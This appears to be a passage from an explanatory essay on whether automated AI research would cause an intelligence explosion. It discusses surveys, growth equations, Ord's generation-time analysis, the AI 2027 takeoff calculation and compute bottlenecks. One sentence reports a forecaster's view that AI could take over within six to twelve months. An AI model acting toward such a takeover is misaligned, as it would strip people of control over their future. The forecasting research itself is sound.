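Economists have begun to estimate whether research effort would rise faster than research difficulty. Tadepalli (2026) finds in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI research could accelerate without extra chips or people only if AI both takes over more research tasks and does them with less computing, and if both improve fast enough. With values based on recent AI progress, research accelerated this way in 49% of his simulations, which leaves the question open.

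### Uneven abilities

AI is much better at some things than at others, which sceptics take as a sign that general superintelligence is far away. Astra solves nearly all of the Tier 4 problems, but when AI agents wrote papers on two open research questions, the original researchers rejected both. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing no improvement in a year when mathematics scores rose sharply.

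Uneven abilities make human-level AI harder to reach, but they also shorten the distance from there to superintelligence. An AI that has just caught up with humans on its last weak task will probably be far ahead on most others.

AI's abilities may also be less uneven than its famous successes and failures suggest. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. AI improved steadily on most of the tasks together, with little sign of it suddenly mastering one small group after another. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, its success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. However, the researchers chose tasks that language models could attempt, and they counted work as a success if it was just good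 enough, while superintelligence would require far more.

### Learning from people

Language models first learn to predict what people write, so it seems natural that they would approach human ability and then level off once they had learned all they could from human writing.

A model trained to imitate people can outperform them. Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on chess games between players rated up to 1,000, and it reached a rating of about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so a model that picks the most popular move avoids many of them. This works only when the mistakes differ, and a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them in the same way. A model can also combine knowledge from thousands of specialists, and no single specialist has all of that knowledge.

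To go much further, an AI has to be able to check its own work, just as a fast mind does to make good use of extra time. AlphaGo Zero could do this because the rules of Go decide who has won. When humans do the checking, they may not recognise an answer that is better than their own. So the limits of human data probably won't stop AI in general, but they may produce an AI that is far beyond us wherever it can check its work and only somewhat better than the best experts elsewhere.

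### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of researchers can't settle how far superintelligence is from human-level AI, but they show that most researchers take neither extreme view. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an early survey that Müller and Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years of high-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance of arriving within thirty.

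AI Impacts has since put similar questions to much larger groups. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, about 300 of whom answered each question about an intelligence explosion. The questions assume that someone has already built high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In one question, respondents estimated how likely it is that a particular argument is broadly correct. The argument is that AI would do nearly all research, creating a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The table gives the median answers.

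| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intelligence-explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

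HLMI is already well above human level as most people understand it, yet the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI. The answers hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, although AI changed enormously. Perhaps the researchers had good reasons that ChatGPT didn't affect, but they may just have given round numbers in answer to a question they seldom think about.

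Grace and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on such forecasts, because the wording of a question can change the answers a lot. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047. For machines doing every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

AI Impacts collected answers for the next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI had moved earlier again, to 2042. Portfolio gives no new figures on an intelligence explosion. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the survey.

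Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a smaller, more recent poll, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already exists, but only 6% said the same of superintelligence. So most of those who think AI has reached human level don't think it is superintelligent yet.

Some close observers now expect AI to cover that distance quickly. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 post by thezvi, puts the chance that someone builds a superintelligence able to automate all AI research during 2027 at not far below 50%. The same post reports that Christiano, who in 2018 was the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. A gradual takeoff is compatible with rapid progress, because AI can improve through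 a long series of slightly better versions and still become superintelligent soon if the versions come out fast enough.

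## When faster minds build faster minds

Suppose AIs as able as human engineers take over making computers faster. Each faster computer then speeds up the AIs designing the next one. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out the consequences in 1985, and Yudkowsky summarized the argument in a few short lines in 1996. Hutter quotes those lines as the most compelling argument for a technological singularity, meaning infinite progress in a finite time.

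### The halving argument

Yudkowsky starts from a version of Moore's law, the observation that computing speed doubles about every two years. If human-level AIs do the research, speed should double every two years of *their* time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so they fit the next two years of work into one calendar year. Later doublings take six months, three months and six weeks, and the total never exceeds four years:

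2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

A million-fold speed-up takes 20 doublings, and the AIs would complete the twentieth about two minutes before the end of the fourth year. It would not feel sudden to them, because they would have experienced 40 years of work, as long as human engineers would need for the same improvement at the old pace.

Hutter remarks that Moore's law would then imply its own breakdown, because progress would speed up rather than slow down, as people usually expect. He thinks physics will probably rule out literal infinity, but today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the process could go a very long way before reaching them.

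The argument has three premises:

1. Research labour is the only input, so engineers who think twice as fast finish in half the time.
2. Ideas get no harder to find, so each doubling takes as much work as the one before.
3. The time per doubling can shrink without limit.

Premise 2 is false for chips, but correcting it changes the result only modestly. If the 18-fold rise in chip researchers since the early 1970s was spread evenly over about twenty doublings, each doubling took about 15% more work than the last. Each doubling in the halving argument would then take about 58% as long as the one before, instead of 50%, and the series would end after 4.7 years instead of four.

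Premise 1 is a bigger problem. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Moore's law has also required more and more capital, and that there is a limit to how quickly factories can bring out a new generation of chips (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). He estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips. Some of that time is spent thinking, but much of it is spent building and testing machines.

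If premise 1 fails, premise 3 usually fails too. Suppose a tenth of the original two years is spent waiting for things that don't speed up. Every doubling then takes at least ten weeks, however fast the engineers think, and an infinite series of doublings would take forever instead of four years.

### The growth model

Software avoids much of this waiting, because a better algorithm can run on existing chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes the feedback loop in AI software from the loops that run through chip technology and chip production. Most recent models of takeoff are about the software loop.

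Ord builds his account of these models on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research turns into progress:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The number β, which is greater than 0, describes how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

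With a fixed number of human researchers, a technology's percentage growth rate falls as its level (A) rises, so people have to keep adding researchers to hold the rate steady.

AI changes this because the technology can supply the researchers. Let A be the computational efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of computing power provides. If C is the total computing power, the AI workforce is

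L = C · A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Now hold C constant, so that only software improves, and divide both sides by A to get the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Better software enlarges the workforce, which raises the growth rate through λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which lowers the rate through β. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with A, and A eventually exceeds any exponential. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last.

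In this model, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, for example, each doubling takes 81% as long as the last. If the first doubling took six months, the infinite series would end after 32 months. If we swap the two values, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, and the series never ends. The halving argument is the special case where λ is 1 and β is 0, so each doubling takes half as long.

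Holding computing power fixed may bias the result in either direction. Companies would in fact keep buying chips, which would speed up progress. But the equation also assumes that extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments, which is doubtful.

### Does difficulty grow faster than the workforce?

A feedback loop doesn't guarantee that the growth rate will rise. Savings that earn compound interest at a constant rate grow by the same percentage each year. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* examines what else a loop needs for its growth rate to increase. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

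Their example starts with one human-level AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more, because the workforce doubles each time.

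Eth and Davidson summarise this in a number, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. In the growth model, their r corresponds to λ/β, whereas Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values can differ. If λ is 1 and β is one third, Ord's r is about 1.7 and Eth and Davidson's is 3.

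The table lists the central estimates that Eth and Davidson report. All but the last come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data a program needs) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (testing whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 |
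| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI, but Epoch's estimate for it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. They then raise their overall estimate to between 1 and 4, because these figures omit gains from many new capabilities and methods. Finally, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the historical gains while their computing power was growing, and the scenario holds it fixed. Each adjustment is a judgement that changes the estimate by a factor of up to about two, which is enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

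*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* likewise finds that estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall on both sides of 1, and calls the underlying data very imperfect. For instance, Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field, which ignores any change in how good they were.

Chips have a much higher r. Davidson earlier estimated it at about 5 for AI chips and 7 for computing hardware in general, though both may be too high. An r of 5 means that each doubling takes about 15% more work than the last, which matches the figure from the growing number of chip researchers. So the evidence for an explosion is strongest for hardware, which also involves the longest waits.

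Software could improve quickly even if r is below 1, though more slowly than if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month, down from about six months when they wrote. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the series ends within three months. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This second case is a fizzle, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson think the best AI systems were already improving by roughly that much each year from better software and more hardware combined.

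A process with r above 1 would also eventually have to slow down as it approached the limits of what software can do on a given set of chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to allow for this. They gave about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. To estimate how far away the limits are, they interviewed people and had others review the guesses. One author later conceded in a comment that the true uncertainty was much wider than their simulations allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

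### An explosion of labour

Ord stresses that A in the growth model measures efficiency, not intelligence. If A rises a million-fold, the same chips can do a million times as much human-level research, but none of the AI researchers is any cleverer. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". The model therefore supports the claim that AIs could do a great deal of research, but it leaves open whether that research would produce better thinking.

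Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that helped more. That is reasonable, but he adds that we still lack an actual model of an intelligence explosion.

Eth and Davidson try to include intelligence by counting an improvement in ability as a doubling if it raises AI's total intellectual output as much as doubling efficiency would. This works for tasks where two ordinary workers can replace one good one, but not for a discovery that no number of ordinary workers would make, because no amount of extra labour is equivalent to it.

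Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might leave an AI weak in fields where no program can check its answers, so A could go to infinity while the AI stayed worse than people at some things.

He also warns that a measure can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose we measure an AI by how many tasks it completes between mistakes. If it makes one mistake in 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, and then none at all, its score becomes infinite, while its success rate rises from 99% to 99.9% to 100%. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, behaves similarly. An infinite horizon would mean only that the AI never fails at the kinds of task in METR's test.

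### How long one round takes

The growth equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. But real AI systems arrive in steps, because researchers have to design and train a new system before it can do any research. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

He compares it to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl gets louder in steps of that length, though it seems to rise smoothly. A smooth equation is good enough for the loudspeaker because the steps are so short, but in AI research a step may last months or years.

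Whether growth is smooth or comes in steps makes a large difference to the mathematics. Suppose that A starts at 2 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If the growth is smooth, A reaches infinity after six months. If A instead increases by A² once at the end of each year, it is 6 after the first year, then 42, 1,806 and more than three million in the following years. This is faster than any exponential, but A never becomes infinite.

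Mathematicians call growth that reaches infinity at a definite time singular. Ord proves that when improvements come in steps, growth is singular only if two conditions both hold:

- **The Zeno condition.** The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds. Zeno was the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner could complete infinitely many steps in a finite time.
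- **The boundlessness condition.** With enough rounds, A passes every level, however high.

If the generation times don't add up to a finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If A has an upper bound, no number of rounds will take it past that bound. If the times do add up to a finite total and A has no upper bound, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and carry A past every level.

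The total time can grow without limit even if each round is shorter than the last. This happens if the first round takes two years and the *n*th generation of machines is *n* times as fast as the first, so that the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. If the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast, the total is only about 3.3 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this difference in 1999, showing that Solomonoff's conclusion did not depend on speed doubling each time.

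Eth and Davidson argue that researchers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain, for instance, would let them cut a two-month run to 20 days and still train a system with ten times the effective computing power. If each run is "somewhat faster than the last", they say, training time could eventually approach zero. But by Ord's theorem it must also fall quickly enough, and Ord expects it to stop falling at some minimum.

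### Fast growth without a singularity

Whether growth is singular is a poor guide to how dramatic it would be in practice. Ord gives two examples that show this once we put numbers in. In one, the first round takes a year, the *n*th takes 1/*n* years, and every round multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it becomes 2, 8 and 2,048, and after just over two years it has 620 digits. This growth isn't singular, because the rounds don't get shorter fast enough.

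In the other, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds 1/*n* to A. This growth is singular, and A becomes infinite after about 100 years and seven months. But in the first 100 years, A rises by only about 500.

The halving argument also changes less than one might expect if we drop the infinity by assuming that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, as before, so computers are 16 times as fast after 3.75 years. After that, their speed doubles four times a year. The table compares this with other assumptions.

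| Assumption | Years to 16 times the speed | Years to 1,000 times | Years to a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, two years per doubling | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| Halving with a minimum of one year | 5 | 11 | 21 |
| Halving with a minimum of three months | 3.75 | 5.25 | 7.75 |
| Halving without a minimum | 3.75 | just under 4 | just under 4 |

If each round takes at least three months, the million-fold speed-up arrives less than four years later than it would with no minimum. With a one-year minimum, it takes 21 years. The length of the shortest possible round therefore matters more for forecasting takeoff than whether the ideal curve goes to infinity.

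According to Ord, the generation time for an improvement ranges from decades for new chipmaking techniques, through months for better pretraining (the long first stage of training), to seconds for a better scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. The quickest loops are also the least powerful. An AI that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will probably find some improvements and then run out, because the model itself hasn't changed. Eth and Davidson hope that methods without long training runs can sustain progress for longer, but say these methods might fail.

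Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases if generation time has a minimum and each round improves A by a constant factor. While people do all the research, A grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than when people did the research. Finally, A levels off as it approaches a limit on what the AI can achieve.

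In the halving example with a three-month minimum, the faster-than-exponential phase lasts less than four years and produces only a 16-fold speed-up. Nearly all of the million-fold speed-up comes in the exponential phase that follows. So a process can transform AI even if its faster-than-exponential phase is brief.

People living through the growth would find it hard to tell which kind it was. Ord imagines that some measure of AI rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. An economist who used the standard equation would conclude that a singularity was coming. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would rise about 300-fold in a year and would never become infinite. No finite set of measurements can settle the question, because the answer depends on what happens at levels that AI has not yet reached. Ord suggests that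 governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how much shorter the rounds could still get.

In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord says that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't think this would make it safe. If AI progress with human researchers alone would follow A(t), a plain tenfold speed-up turns it into A(10t). There is no feedback and no singularity, but each calendar year brings a decade of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise expects very rapid technological progress once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even without a software feedback loop.

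If computing speed doubles every two years, a tenfold speed-up in that progress makes it double five times a year. That is faster than in the halving argument, where the doubling time stops shrinking at three months, or four doublings a year.

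## Dividing human research time by a multiplier

Many takeoff forecasts come from estimating how long human researchers would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence without AI help, then dividing that time by the R&D multiplier. The multiplier is how many times faster research goes with AI help than with humans alone. If humans alone would need 100 years, a multiplier of 10 cuts the wait to 10 years, and a multiplier of 250 to about five months.

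This method separates the difficulty of the research from the speed of the researchers, but errors in the two estimates multiply. A forecaster who doubles the human-only time and halves the multiplier gets a takeoff four times as long, and nobody has good data on either number.

### The AI 2027 calculation

The best-known example is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario that imagines superintelligence arriving at the end of that year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explain the calculation behind it. They assume that a leading AI company has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, and then estimate the time to three further milestones:

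- **Superhuman coder.** It does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best human coder and 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 copies for each human researcher.
- **Superhuman AI researcher.** It does the whole research job that well and that fast, including deciding which experiments to run.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher.** It is twice as far above the company's best human researcher as that person is above the median one.
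- **Artificial superintelligence.** It has a similar lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task.

The table gives their median estimates for each step. The human-only time is how long people would take with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed supply of chips.

| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier at start and end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
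| AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

So 118 years of human research shrink to about a year or less. The multiplier rises during each step, because the AI doing the research keeps getting better. At a constant 25x, the 19-year step would take nine months, and at a constant 250x it would take four weeks. If the multiplier grows by a constant percentage for each human-only year of progress, the time is

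T/m × (1 − 1/g) / ln g

where T is the human-only time, m is the multiplier at the start and g is how many times larger it is at the end. With T = 19, m = 25 and g = 10, this gives 0.30 years.

The short takeoff depends heavily on the multiplier's growth. The last two steps would take more than four and a half years if the multiplier stopped at 25, and the whole takeoff would take almost 24 years if it stayed at 5.

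The ranges are also very wide. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median date for superintelligence at April 2028, but their 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The professional forecasters they consulted, only three of whom answered, expected the middle step to take a year rather than 0.3 years. Their median human-only time was shorter, at 11.5 years, so they must have expected much smaller speed-ups.

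### Where the estimates come from

The calculation of the 19 years starts from Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that by the time AI matches the median researcher at the company, the field will have done about ten years' worth of research at its 2025 pace. They guess that humans would then need five more years to build a superhuman AI researcher, which raises the total from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The step to the next milestone is defined as twice as big, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 years. If they had guessed ten more years instead of five, the same method would give 60 years instead of 19.

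These numbers also imply that AI's research ability doubles about four times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson's adjusted range for r, a similar quantity, was 0.5 to 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend a higher figure because most estimates of r measure how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results, and so leave out abilities the old algorithms would never have reached. They compare this to Magnus Carlsen, who they think could study chess for billions of years without matching today's best programs. The comparison supports their high estimate of the gains from better algorithms, but it counts against the idea that a human-like mind needs only more time to become superintelligent.

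To estimate the superhuman coder's multiplier, they list ways it would help if coding took almost no time. For example, a company could switch its chips to the most urgent project as soon as the code was ready, and catch more bugs before starting an experiment. Multiplying the estimated gains gives 5.8, which they reduce to 5. They estimate that coding itself becomes about 100 times faster, but researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for them to finish.

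When they applied the same method to the superhuman AI researcher, it gave a multiplier of 417. They thought this was too high and used two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. Because the first method overshot by a factor of about 17 at this milestone, it is only weak support for the figure at another, as they partly acknowledge.

The calculation that gives 26 is more useful here, because it separates speed from everything else:

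1. Every researcher works 30 times faster, but the company has no more chips, so each has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of their own time. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this reduces their hourly progress to 22% of normal, which leaves a multiplier of about 7.
2. Having 30 times as many researchers adds a factor of 3.
3. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher adds a factor of 2.5.
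4. The AIs are mostly copies of one another and share blind spots, which takes away about half of the gain.

The 22% figure is based on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median guess was that they would work at 60% of their usual pace with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because work at leading companies needs more computing, and then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the computing power. Using the original 60% would have given a speed multiplier of about 14 instead of 7.

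The later multipliers come from another small survey, of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median guess was that a company would progress 6.25 times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one, compared with all being as good as its median one. Choosing better experiments alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. Two steps of 3.25 each give a factor of about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. A rough allowance for the last step multiplies it by another 8.

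In this forecast, thinking 30 times faster contributes a factor of 7 to a final multiplier of 2,000. The rise from 25 to 2,000 comes entirely from better thinking. Someone who cites *AI 2027* to show what speed can do is therefore relying on a guess about how much better than people an AI could become at choosing experiments.

Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer in December 2025 that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. They also published a new model that month. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because they now expect smaller speed-ups before that point.

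### Would humans get there alone?

The division only works if humans would eventually build superintelligence without AI help. If they never would, the human-only time is infinite, and it is still infinite after dividing by 250.

This could happen if ideas become harder to find so quickly that progress almost stops, which is an extreme form of Thorstad's objection. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this, giving a 10% chance that the last step alone would take humans more than a million years on fixed hardware. Even at 2,000 times the human pace, a million years of human research would take 500 years.

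The multiplier would also be infinite if superintelligence needs an idea that humans are unable to have, because an AI that had the idea would have done in a finite time what people could never do. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they aren't sure how to handle this problem. If Deutsch is right that people can understand anything that can be understood, the problem never arises. If he is wrong, the method can still describe progress up to the first such idea, but it can't predict how long the AI will take to find it.

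### Progress that comes from more hardware

Another mistake is to apply the multiplier to progress that AI researchers don't speed up. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of recent AI progress to better software and the rest to a fast-growing supply of chips. Suppose a forecaster extends the recent trend and concludes that humans would reach superintelligence in 20 years. A tenfold multiplier on software would make overall progress (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5, times as fast, so superintelligence would take 3.6 years, rather than the two years you get by dividing 20 by ten. With very large multipliers, the mistake makes the forecast too short by a factor of almost two.

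Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this by holding hardware fixed in both halves of their calculation. But researchers have never worked for years on a fixed supply of chips, so there is no record to base the human-only estimate on. Past progress in algorithms may even be a misleading guide to progress on fixed hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) cite evidence that many improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones.

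They illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which an AI's capability is T × A or T × T, whichever is smaller. T is the computing power used to train it, and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until the company gets more chips. In this case, many fast researchers could make one big improvement in algorithms and then have to wait for hardware.

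### The slow corporation

The remaining assumption is that faster labour produces faster progress. In the AI 2027 estimate, thinking 30 times faster makes progress only 7 times faster, and a sceptic might say that even 7 is too high. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to test such doubts by asking what would happen if researchers were slower.

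They imagine three companies that each have the same total computing power, equal to ten million H100 chips running for a year:

| Company | Time to work | Workforce | Quality of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | None above today's median |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | As at a leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, so they experience 50 years in each calendar year. Greenblatt, the main author, thinks NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week, so moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp speeds up progress at least tenfold. The move from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, so he expects at least a tenfold speedup there too, and his best guess is 20.

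He takes into account that extra workers help less in a large company. SlowCorp has a fifth as many workers as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. Under his assumptions about crowding, each change in headcount makes about a threefold difference.

The slowdown may hurt research more than the speed-up would help it. People need time to get started on a project, so they get much less done in a week than a fiftieth of what they would do in a year. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, who may matter more than the median ones. And extra research effort may have diminishing returns, as water does for a wheat farmer, who would lose most of the crop with almost no water but would hardly grow any more wheat with 100 times more than they need.

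Greenblatt doubts that the last point makes much difference. The computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, which suggests to him that research doesn't depend on a narrow balance between labour and chips. Another worry is that human researchers may already be close to the limit of what faster or better labour can achieve. In reply, he imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do but have about as much computing power. To them, our AI companies would look like AutomatedCorp. They could argue that faster thinking would be of little use because computing power was the real limit, and they would be wrong. We might be making the same mistake. This is a good reason not to assume that the benefits of speed run out exactly at the human level, but it doesn't show where they do.

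Some readers found the comparison misleading. One pointed out that SlowCorp not only has less labour but also uses methods from a world with a very different balance of labour and chips. AutomatedCorp has more labour, but its methods also come from a different world. If we judge how much AutomatedCorp would gain by how badly SlowCorp would do, we may therefore overestimate the gain. The same reader thought, though, that AutomatedCorp would have plenty of labour to adapt its methods.

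Another reader objected that SlowCorp would need about 500 million chips to use a year's worth of computing in one week, and that a training run doesn't usually go ten times faster on ten times as many chips. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore such difficulties, but it is hard to know whether they do when they imagine SlowCorp failing.

The thought experiment is most useful for exposing inconsistency. Anyone who believes that SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would barely benefit has to explain the difference. The argument doesn't work against those who believe that chips matter far more than people, because they can consistently say that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp. Even Greenblatt's best guess is only a 20-fold gain from labour that is 50 times faster, 50 times more numerous and better on average.

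### Can thinking replace computing power?

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can stand in for another. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson applies it to AI research:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is the amount of thinking by people or AIs. All three start at 1. ρ (rho) measures how easily thinking can replace computing power.

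If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can do. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the computing term is left, so Y can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). This ceiling is 32 if ρ is −0.2 and only 2 if ρ is −1, in which case unlimited thinking at most doubles the pace. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which has no ceiling.

| ρ | Pace with 30 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
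|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 4.1 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 5.5 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

Estimates from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, and one for American manufacturing is about −0.4. If AI research were like manufacturing, no multiplier could reach 6, let alone 250.

Davidson thinks AI research is different from manufacturing, and that its ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. The manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, so they are a poor guide to what a million-fold increase in labour would do. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of having workers who think faster or better. And researchers can get around a shortage in ways that a washing machine factory can't, such as by running smaller experiments or stopping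 bad ones early.

His most interesting argument is that researchers need experiments, rather than chips themselves. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same chips, so the number of experiments also grows during a software explosion. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms don't let labs run more of those. But the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so such experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, yet progress in algorithms doesn't seem to have slowed.

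Davidson still gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce a 100,000-fold gain in effective training computing within a year. He also says that a ρ of −0.2 would make little difference early on, which is true for modest increases in labour. But with 1,000 times the labour, it cuts the pace from 32 times the starting rate to 10 times.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for the answer in data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company can easily replace researchers with computing, it should respond by buying much more computing per researcher. They measured this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ), and a value above 1 means there is no ceiling.

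They got opposite answers from the same 27 yearly observations. When they counted computing power directly, σ was 2.58, so thinking could easily replace computing power. When they adjusted for the growing size of the largest models, which in effect counts large experiments instead, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

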